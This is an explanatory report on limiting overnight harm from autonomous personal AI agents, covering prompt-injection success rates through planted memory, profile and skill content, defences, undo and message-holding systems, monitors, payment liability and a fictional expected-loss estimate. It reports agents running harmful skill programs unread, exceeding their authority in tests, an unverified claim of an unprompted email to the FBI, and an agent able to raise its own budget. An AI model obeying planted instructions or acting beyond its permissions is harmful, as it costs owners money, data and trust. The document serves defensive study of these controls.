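Opus 4.6 was the model most resistant to instructions hidden in a skill's description, which worked on it 3.3% of the time. But harmful programs inside a skill worked every time, because the agent ran them without reading them. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the programs first, which reduced their success rate to 77.1%.

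The researchers tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates under attack.

| Defence | Nothing planted | Memory | Profile and rules | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in the memory file | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules in the instructions | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
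| Checklist, loaded every session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

One question on the checklist is whether the agent can undo the action. The checklist worked well against planted text, but only if someone loaded it at the start of each session, since the agent didn't open it unprompted. Another defence was an instruction to get approval before the agent changed its own memory and profile. With that instruction in place, the average rate of successful planting fell from 87% to 5%, but no model accepted more than 13.2% of legitimate updates. All of these defences are instructions to the model rather than enforced limits.

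These rates don't predict how often an owner will suffer such an attack. The test software sent its prompts over Telegram, a channel that OpenClaw uses to talk to its owner, so an attacker who can only send email may succeed less often. But the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever the agent asked for confirmation, and some owners would have said yes. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found success rates for data theft from 0% to 80%, depending on the agent software and the model.

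Like a monitor's miss rate, these success rates don't measure severity. Leaking an approximate location and leaking a psychiatric evaluation each count as one failure.

### What it takes to undo an action

A budget could still work for severe actions if the owner could reverse most of them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

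- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to restore it can do so without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If an action fails these conditions, the owner may still be able to compensate for it by taking a further step that leads to an acceptable result with limited loss, such as cancelling a hotel room for a fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction between reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. The conditions apply to the five kinds of harmful action roughly as follows.

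| Kind of action | What the owner can do | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Get a refund, cancel, or claim from the bank | Fees, and whatever the seller and the bank refuse to return |
| Deleting | Restore from the bin or a backup | Anything newer than the backup |
| Changing access | Change the setting back | Whatever somebody saw or copied in the meantime |
| Sending | Send a correction | What the recipient knows and has already done |
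| Disclosing | Change a leaked password or cancel a leaked card | The information itself |

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call. They marked 115 of the 203 that change something, or 57%, as irreversible. The labels are drafts that AI helped to write, and they depend heavily on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had.

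### Payments and the reporting clock

How much of an unauthorised payment an American owner can recover depends partly on how soon they report it. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a customer owes after someone steals their debit card or other means of access. The limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. After that it rises to $500. The reference card *Debit Card Disputes* (2023) explains that if the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, there is no limit on what they owe for transfers made after those 60 days.

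The $500 tier has a formula. Let A be the unauthorised transfers in the first two business days after the customer learns of the theft, and B the later ones, up to the report. The customer owes at most

min($500, min($50, A) + B)

B includes only transfers that the bank can show an earlier report would have prevented, according to Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability*. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that their card is gone and reports it on Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The sum is $50 + $600 = $650, which is over the $500 cap, so the customer owes $500. If the customer had reported the loss by midnight on Wednesday, they would have owed only $50.

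The two-day period starts only when the customer learns of the theft, so an owner who is asleep when it happens loses none of that time. But the 60-day deadline runs from the statement, whether or not anyone reads it, so an owner who lets an agent file the bank's emails could miss it without ever seeing the payment.

It is unsettled whether any of this protects an owner from their own agent. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer's Liability for Unauthorized Transfers* points out that the $500 tier applies only when a card or other access device has been lost or stolen. An agent that overspends usually hasn't stolen anything. The payment must also be unauthorised, which under Regulation E means that someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and that the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone the consumer gave the card to, until the consumer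 tells the bank that this person may no longer use it.

A bank could argue that the owner gave the agent the card and has to accept what it bought. The owner could reply that the exception applies to persons, and software isn't one, although the company that runs the agent might be. The owner's case seems strongest after a prompt injection, because the official commentary treats a payment as unauthorised if someone got the card from the consumer by fraud. But the attacker may never hold the card in such a case, since the agent pays with it. The owner's case is weakest when the owner keeps what the agent bought, as with the journalist who received the eggs their agent spent $31 on.

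Until a court or regulator decides, it seems prudent to count an agent's payment as the owner's loss, minus any refund from the seller. An owner who disconnects an agent after a bad purchase should also tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission to pay, because otherwise the exception may continue to apply.

### Deletions and access changes

Deletion is the easiest harm to reverse if a copy exists where the agent can't delete it, but restoring that copy can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had somebody else change it, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. In all eight cases this wiped out the later work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit saved the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An owner who finds damage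 should therefore check what has changed since it happened before restoring a whole folder.

Whether a lost draft can be recovered can depend on details as small as the browser and the type of text field. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a formatted editor was lost in all three. These were a few tests on artificial pages, but they show why it isn't safe to assume that something can be recovered just because an undo command exists.

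An owner can reverse an access change in seconds, which stops further loss but doesn't recover data that has already leaked. If an agent makes a folder public at 1 a.m. and the owner makes it private again at 8 a.m., the loss depends on who opened it during those seven hours, which the service's access log may show. The exposure window therefore has to run until someone changes the setting back, even if the agent stopped hours earlier.

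### Undo for agents

Much of the work on undoing agents' actions goes back to *GoEX*, a 2024 paper by Patil, Zhang and colleagues. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve the action in advance, so an agent should act first and let its user reverse whatever turns out wrong.

GoEX is a runtime that pairs each action with an undo action. When the agent uses a service for the first time, a language model writes the reverse call. The system then records whether the reversal worked, so the model should be wrong at most once for each kind of call. Developers who want more certainty can write the pairs themselves. GoEX saves versions of files, and for databases it can also hold a change open until the user accepts it. Patil and colleagues suggest making email deletion reversible by keeping a local copy of each message before the agent deletes it.

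Later systems extend this to whole tasks. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the task fails, while STRATUS logs the actions taken so far so that a separate agent can undo them in reverse order. POLAR scores how reversible each action is. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services should offer their own undo call and state its deadline. If a booking involves several companies, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole booking.

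If an agent places an order at 1 a.m. with a shop that allows two hours for cancellations, an owner who wakes at seven will be too late to cancel. An estimate should deduct a recovery only if the owner is likely to notice before the deadline.

Few agents can undo anything outside their own memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments. Most of the systems also didn't record which information led to which actions, so an owner who finds a false entry in an agent's memory usually has no list of actions to reverse.

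Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi would still class a message to outsiders as irreversible, because its readers may remember it. Their view is safer for estimating damage, since deleting the message prevents harm only from people who haven't read it yet. Patil and colleagues accept that an email can't be undone after a short time, so they rely on permissions instead, such as letting the agent read mail but not send it.

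### A message nobody can recall

In September 2026, X users shared screenshots of a Reddit post claiming that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the poster's connected Gmail account without being asked. One X post with the screenshots had more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026), which found no independent evidence that the email existed. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) couldn't verify the story either, and the Reddit post is no longer available, so the claim is not evidence that agents send emails without being asked.

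If an agent did send such an email, the owner could delete the copy in the sent folder, but the FBI would still have its own. The owner could write again to explain, which might prevent most of the harm or might draw more attention to the first email. A cap on the number of messages would not have helped unless it was set to zero.

The recipient also has little reason to doubt a message like this. Wang, Tu and colleagues note that mail an agent sends from the owner's account passes the same technical checks as mail the owner writes. A client who receives a forged contract termination may have hired someone else by the time the owner wakes up.

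### Holding messages back

Since the owner can't recall an email, several systems delay sending it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that treats a group of steps as one transaction. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car, then email a confirmation of the trip. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until everything succeeds. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other two and discards the email.

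The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should have been held back because a tool had failed, a step had timed out or something else had gone wrong in the task.

| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 of 500 |
| Atomix, holding emails | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 of 500 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test. Two older methods matched it on both tests once the researchers set them up for email, so the protection seems to come from holding the message rather than from Atomix's design. The last row shows how much that protection depends on someone labelling the tools correctly.

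But this test counted an email as invalid only if a step in the task had failed or the software had vetoed it. If every step works but the agent has attached the wrong file, Atomix sends the email. It can check the content before release, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave that check to whoever installs the system.

A delay therefore prevents harm only if someone or something examines the queue. Let c be the share of harmful messages that are checked before release, and q the chance that a check catches a harmful message. The delay then stops a share c × q of the harmful messages. Suppose an agent sends messages at a steady rate while its owner sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the owner catches half of the harmful messages they read.

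| Rule | Still in the queue at 7 a.m. | Harmful messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0% | 0% |
| Two-hour delay | 25% | 12.5% |
| Hold until the owner releases them | 100% | 50% |
| Two-hour delay, owner doesn't look | 25% | 0% |

With the two-hour delay, a message the agent writes at 1 a.m. goes out at 3 a.m. while the owner is asleep. Holding everything until morning works much better, but then the agent can't settle anything with other people overnight.

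A monitor can check the queue at any hour, though it will miss some messages. It can also look at the whole batch before anything goes out. Thirty almost identical messages waiting together are better evidence of a fault than the same messages seen one by one. *Cordon* (2026) holds outside effects and releases them only after validating the entire task.

Software can use what the agent has read to decide which messages need a check, much like the bans on combining reading and sending. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 2,158 recorded runs. Once the agent has read data, the rule requires approval for any call that could send data out. It would have paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval before every change. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a way for data to get out. Across 1,209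 harmless runs, it needed only nine more approvals than the other rule. Both rules still required about 1.6 approvals a run, enough to tire an owner who delegates many tasks.

### Putting a value on a disclosure

To include leaks in a budget or an expected loss, somebody has to put a value on them. The usual ingredients are the number of people the data is about, its sensitivity, and who received it. A simple score multiplies them:

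value = people × sensitivity × recipient

The number of people affected is the easiest to find, but on its own it ranks leaks badly. By that measure, a list of 500 customers' names and email addresses is 500 times as bad as one person's psychiatric evaluation. Multiplying by the sensitivity score is meant to correct this, but the ranking then depends on the scale somebody chose. If sensitivity runs from 1 to 5, the customer list scores 500 and the evaluation scores 5. If it runs from 1 to 1,000, the list still scores 500 but the evaluation scores 1,000.

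The recipient can matter more than either. In the live OpenClaw test, the psychiatric evaluation went to the researchers' own address and harmed nobody. The same email could cost someone their job if it went to an employer, or might be useful if it went to a new doctor. How sensitive the data is also depends on who receives it. A home address is far more sensitive in the hands of a stalker than a delivery company, while an employer might care about a medical record but not the address. A single multiplier for each recipient can't represent this. Any recipient can also forward what they receive.

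The total harm from leaks also isn't simply the sum of the harm from each one. Sending the same file to the same person twice does little more harm than sending it once, but a date of birth, an address and a passport scan may each be of limited use alone and enough together for identity fraud. Much of the loss can also fall on other people, such as customers or colleagues whose details are in the owner's mail, so an estimate of the owner's loss leaves it out.

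It may be more useful to ask what the owner could do after a leak. They can change a leaked password or cancel a card, and the loss is then roughly the cost of doing so plus any money stolen first, which a budget can include. A passport is slower and more expensive to replace, and the owner can't change their medical history at all. Any price for a leak of information like that is a guess, and so is a residual-loss charge based on it. Even without a price, the owner can keep records such as a psychiatric evaluation in a folder the agent can't read.

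## One assistant over one night: an estimate by each method

The case in this section, including its probabilities and losses, is fictional. An assistant can use its owner's personal Gmail account, files and payment card, much like the OpenClaw agent that Wang and colleagues attacked in their live test. At 01:00 it starts sending six wrong messages a minute, each to one person the owner already writes to. The owner stops it at 07:10, so the exposure window is 370 minutes. With no limit, the assistant sends 6 × 370 = 2,220 messages.

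### What Gmail would allow

Gmail's sending limits would interrupt this run. Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails* limits a personal account to 500 emails a day, which the assistant would reach after 83 minutes, at 02:23. Google says a Workspace business account can send 2,000 messages in any 24 hours, which the assistant would reach at 06:33.

The assistant might be able to send more than 500 messages. Google says users who reach the limit can send again within 1 to 24 hours, but not how much of the allowance comes back. If all 500 came back after an hour each time, the assistant could send 1,500 messages by 07:10. According to Google's *Resolve errors*, Gmail can also take several minutes to start refusing messages over the limit, which could let through a few dozen more. The rest of this example uses 500.

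Gmail also limits how fast an app can work, but this limit is too high to matter here. An app gets 6,000 quota units a minute for each user, and sending a message uses 100, according to Google. The assistant could send 60 messages a minute, ten times its speed in the example, and use up the day's 500 in just over eight minutes. These quotas apply to software projects created since 1 May 2026, and older projects may have different ones.

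The damage in this example would be much greater if each message went to many people. On Workspace, one message can go to 500 people outside the organization, and an account can write to 2,000 different outsiders a day. At six messages a minute, the assistant could reach all 2,000 with four messages in 40 seconds. Limiting it to 20 recipients, rather than 20 messages, would prevent this.

Using up the quota also makes the damage harder to repair. Every program the owner sends mail from draws on the same daily allowance, so at 07:10 the owner may be unable to email corrections. In the worst case, Gmail would block the owner from sending mail until 02:23 the following night.

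### A rate limit, a budget and a monitor

A token bucket that allows a burst of 5 messages and then 10 an hour would have let through 5 + 10 × 370/60 = 66.7, or 66 whole messages, over 370 minutes. A budget of 20 messages would have stopped the assistant after 20. The monitor would have paused it at the 18th message, which is the average detection delay calculated earlier for a fault that changes who the agent writes to. The table shows each control working alone.

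| Control | Wrong messages sent | Time of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,220 | 07:10 |
| Workspace quota | 2,000 | 06:33 |
| Personal Gmail quota | 500 | 02:23 |
| Rate limit | 66 | 07:06 |
| Budget of 20 | 20 | 01:03 |
| Monitor | 18 | 01:03 |

The estimate of 18 messages with a monitor is the least reliable in the table, because a monitor can miss a fault. If it misses 17% of faults, as in Anthropic's test on real cases, the average is 0.83 × 18 + 0.17 × 500, or about 100 messages. Adding the rate limit reduces the average to 26, because the assistant can then send only 66 messages when the monitor misses the fault.

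### When a rate limit slows the monitor

A rate limit gives a person more time to react. If the owner wakes at 02:00, the assistant will have sent 15 messages with the rate limit and 360 without it. The rate limit also makes a budget of 20 last until 02:30 instead of 01:03.

But a rate limit can delay a monitor that counts only the messages the limit lets through. The first five messages go out within a minute, and after that one goes out every six minutes. The 18th therefore goes out after 13 × 6 = 78 minutes, at 02:18, instead of after three minutes.

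The assistant still sends 18 messages, but adding the rate limit makes the outcome worse if the owner also holds every message for 30 minutes before delivery. Without the rate limit, the monitor pauses the assistant at 01:03, when all 18 messages are still waiting, and nobody receives any. With it, the pause comes at 02:18, when the 5 + 48/6 = 13 messages sent in the first 48 minutes have already been delivered.

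The monitor can avoid this by counting all attempts, including those the rate limit blocks. If the assistant keeps trying to send six messages a minute, the monitor counts the 18th attempt at 01:03, when the rate limit has let only five messages through.

| Set-up with a 30-minute delay | Monitor acts | Messages admitted | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, no rate limit | 01:03 | 18 | 0 |
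| Rate limit, monitor counts admitted messages | 02:18 | 18 | 13 |
| Rate limit, monitor counts all attempts | 01:03 | 5 | 0 |

These figures assume that pausing the assistant also freezes the queue of waiting messages.

Researchers have long used refused attempts as evidence that something is wrong. At Hewlett-Packard Labs, Williamson proposed a rate limiter against email viruses, which send messages far faster than people do and to many different addresses. Twycross and Williamson built a program on the same principle, described in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). In the usual design, excess requests wait in a queue, and a long queue triggers an alarm. The assistant in the example would have 13 messages waiting after three minutes.

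Counting attempts works less well if the assistant retries one refused message instead of moving on to the next. Google advises software to wait one second after a refusal, then two, then four, up to a maximum that is usually 32 or 64 seconds. An assistant that does this reaches its 18th attempt after five to seven minutes. Most of those attempts are repeats, and a monitor that ignores repeats would take 72 minutes. A separate alarm for repeated refusals, for example ten in an hour, would help.

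### One message that carries a whole folder

Suppose that at 01:00 the assistant sends a stranger one message with a 20 MB folder of tax records attached, and then nothing else. The rate limit, the budget and the monitor all allow at least one message, so none of them stops the leak. The 30-minute delay doesn't stop it either, because nothing raises an alarm before 01:30.

Gmail's quotas wouldn't stop this leak either. Google revised them in 2026 partly to guard against "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning large amounts of data leaving by accident, but this leak uses only 100 of the 6,000 units allowed per minute. The folder also fits within the 25 MB that most Workspace editions allow in a message.

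In the tax example, a list of approved recipients reduces the leak to strangers from 20 MB to zero. The list doesn't prevent the assistant from sending the folder to the wrong person on it, or to an attacker who has taken over a friend's mailbox. In a similar example from Du and colleagues, an agent has to process a price quote and acknowledge it to a named person. The quote contains planted instructions to email it to an outside auditor as well, and RATION blocks that email because the auditor isn't the recipient the user named.

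The list also has to cover file sharing. Google (2026) describes tools that let agents manage permissions in Google Drive, so an agent with these tools could give a stranger access to the folder without attaching anything to an email.

A data-volume cap limits how many bytes can leave, whoever receives them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, keeps budgets for the data an agent reads, writes and exchanges with outside services. Before an operation starts, it can reserve the maximum that operation might use. With a cap of 1 MB a night, such a system would refuse the 20 MB message.

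The assistant could still send 1 MB, or 5% of the folder. That much data holds roughly 300 pages of plain text, which could include every password and account number the owner has. A volume cap therefore limits bulk leaks but does not stop short secrets from getting out.

The owner could also let the assistant write drafts but not send them. Google's list of Gmail tools for agents includes drafting but not sending, and Google's *MCP Tools Reference* notes that the drafting tool can't yet attach files. With only these tools, the assistant would leave 2,220 drafts for the owner to find in the morning. But it couldn't send any useful messages overnight either. The owner would also have to check the assistant's other tools, because Google's tools for Chat can send replies.

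### Deletion and spending

Suppose instead that the assistant starts deleting all 20,000 messages in a mailbox. Gmail's quota allows 600 single permanent deletions a minute, so deleting them one at a time would take at least 33 minutes. But Nylas, a company that makes email software, says one bulk request can delete up to 1,000 messages, so twenty requests would empty the mailbox. At six requests a minute, that would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

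If the controls count requests, the budget of 20 is exactly enough to delete everything, the monitor acts only after 18,000 deletions, and the rate limit only delays the last deletion to 02:30. If they count messages instead, the assistant can delete at most 20 messages under the budget, 18 under the monitor or 66 under the rate limit.

A narrower permission works better than either count. Nylas notes that permanently deleting Gmail messages, one at a time or in bulk, requires the full-access permission. Without it, the assistant can still move mail to the bin, but the owner can restore it in the morning.

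For spending, suppose the assistant places a wrong $40 order every ten minutes. By 07:10 it has placed 37 orders for $1,480. The rate limit never takes effect, because six orders an hour is below the limit of ten. A budget of 20 orders allows $800 of spending, and a monitor that acts at the 18th order allows $720. A $200 prepaid card allows $200, or five orders. If the assistant buys one $1,500 flight instead, every limit on the number of orders allows the purchase, but the card declines it.

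Refunds may reduce the loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the chance of detecting the harm in time by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the owner has a 60% chance of noticing before the sellers' deadlines and then a 50% chance of a refund, they recover 30% of the loss on average, which reduces it from $1,480 to $1,036. The owner would probably recover less from an attack, because a capable attacker hides the evidence and targets what is hard to get back.

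A dollar cap in the assistant's own software works only if the software enforces it correctly. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, has budgets for text, tool calls and dollars. An early version kept running after the dollar budget was gone. It also accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance when it passed work to another agent. The developers have fixed both bugs. A prepaid card avoids this kind of bug because the card company enforces the limit.

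### From counts to an expected loss

To get an expected loss, the owner has to add probabilities and costs. Suppose the assistant develops a fault on one night in 1,000. A fault always produces the run of wrong messages, at $2 each, and sometimes other harm as well. The safeguards in the last column are:

- a budget of 20 messages
- a recipient list and a data-volume cap that together stop 90% of leaks
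- no permission to delete permanently, so that restoring the mail costs only $50 worth of time
- a $200 prepaid card

| Harm | Chance, given a fault | Loss if it happens (range) | Expected loss, Gmail quota only | Expected loss, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages | 100% | $1,000 ($250–$5,000) | $1,000 | $40 |
| Leaked folder | 5% | $20,000 ($1,000–$200,000) | $1,000 | $100 |
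| Emptied mailbox | 2% | $5,000 ($500–$20,000) | $100 | $1 |
| Wrong purchases | 10% | $1,480 ($300–$5,000) | $148 | $20 |
| Total per fault | | | $2,248 | $161 |

At one fault per 1,000 nights, the expected loss is $821 a year with only the Gmail quota and $59 a year with the safeguards. The loss is zero on 999 nights in 1,000, but a fault that includes the leak costs more than $20,000.

The message budget alone would cut the expected loss by 43%, and the controls on leaks alone would cut it by 40%. Together they would cut it by 83%, because they reduce different losses. Adding the monitor to the budget would stop the assistant only two messages earlier, which would save about $1 a year. The monitor would be more useful as a replacement for the budget if the owner regularly needs the assistant to send more than 20 useful messages a night. The budget would block the messages above 20, and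 the table doesn't account for that.

The one-in-1,000 nightly chance is a guess, and the published numbers are poor substitutes. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2% of test runs. Using that rate as the nightly chance would raise the expected loss to about $158,000 a year. But an agent can exceed its authority in trivial ways, and doing so in a test isn't the same as sending wrong messages for six hours.

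To estimate how often attacks will succeed, we need to know how often they arrive as well as their success rate. With RATION, 16.5% of the attacks on the DTap benchmark succeeded. If we guess that a comparable attack reaches the owner's mailbox once every 200 nights, one would succeed about every 1,200 nights.

Incident catalogues can't supply the rate either, because their contents depend on who reports the incidents. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), all 17 records of fully autonomous agents failing in live use involved actual harm, compared with only one of the 20 records that came from responsible disclosures by researchers.

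The cost estimates are no more certain. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 31 public loss events, such as the $190 million data breach at the bank Capital One, as a rough check on severity, but none of them is an insurance claim for an AI agent. The paper draws three weak claims from these events, including that losses from agents working with documents or websites often start smaller but can add up across many users.

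The table also assumes that the safeguards don't change how often faults occur, much as Srivastava and Sah's formula assumes that the level of automation doesn't. *R-BED* (2026) instead lets the probability of failure depend on how the system is set up. It also separately covers harm that occurs without any failure, such as deliberate misuse, which the table leaves out.

### Which inputs matter most

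The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. Both loss columns are in dollars a year.

| Input | Range | Gmail quota only | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault per night | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | $82–$8,205 | $6–$588 |
| Cost of the leak | $1,000–$200,000 | $474–$4,106 | $24–$387 |
| Cost of one wrong message | $0.50–$10 | $547–$2,281 | $48–$117 |
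| Chance that a fault includes the leak | 1%–20% | $529–$1,916 | $30–$168 |
| Share of leaks that the controls stop | 50%–99% | No effect | $205–$26 |
| Loss from wrong purchases | $300–$5,000 | $777–$949 | $59 |
| Cost of losing the mailbox | $500–$20,000 | $788–$930 | $59 |
| Time the owner stops the assistant | 01:30–09:00 | $537–$837 | $56–$59 |

The chance of a fault matters most, partly because its range is so wide. It multiplies every loss equally, so it affects whether the assistant is worth using but not which safeguard reduces the loss by the largest share. The cost of the leak matters second most, and it affects the choice of safeguard. If the leak costs $1,000, the leak controls prevent $45 of expected loss per fault and the message budget prevents $960, but if the leak costs $200,000, the leak controls prevent $9,000.

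The stopping time hardly matters in this example because other limits take effect first. Gmail blocks the messages at 02:23, the leak needs only one message, and the mailbox is empty within four minutes. Without the Gmail quota, stopping at 09:00 instead of 07:10 would add 660 messages, or $1,320 per fault.

The exact message cap matters little too. Replacing the budget of 20 messages with the rate limit's 66 adds only $34 a year. Raising the share of leaks stopped from 90% to 99% would save about as much, $33 a year. To do that, the owner could keep the recipient list short and apply it to shared files as well as mail.

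The last table compares the methods on the same night. The expected losses in the bottom row are per fault and assume that only the Gmail quota is in place.

| Method | Wrong messages | One message with the folder | Deletion from a mailbox of 20,000 | $40 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail quota only | 500 | Whole folder | All | $1,480 |
| Permission withheld | 0 if the assistant can only draft | 0 if it can't read the folder | 0 permanently, without full access | $0 without a card |
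| Recipient list | 500, all to approved people | 0 to strangers | No effect | No effect |
| Data-volume cap of 1 MB | Little effect on short messages | At most 1 MB | No effect | No effect |
| Rate limit | 66 | Whole folder | All if it counts requests, 66 if it counts messages | $1,480 |
| Budget of 20 | 20 | Whole folder | All if it counts requests, 20 if it counts messages | $800 |
| Monitor that acts at the 18th action | 18, if it detects the fault | Whole folder | 18,000 if it counts requests, 18 if it counts messages | $720 |
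| Monitor with a 30-minute sending delay | 0, if it detects the fault | Whole folder | Delay has no effect | Delay has no effect |
| $200 prepaid card | No effect | No effect | No effect | $200 |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $148 |
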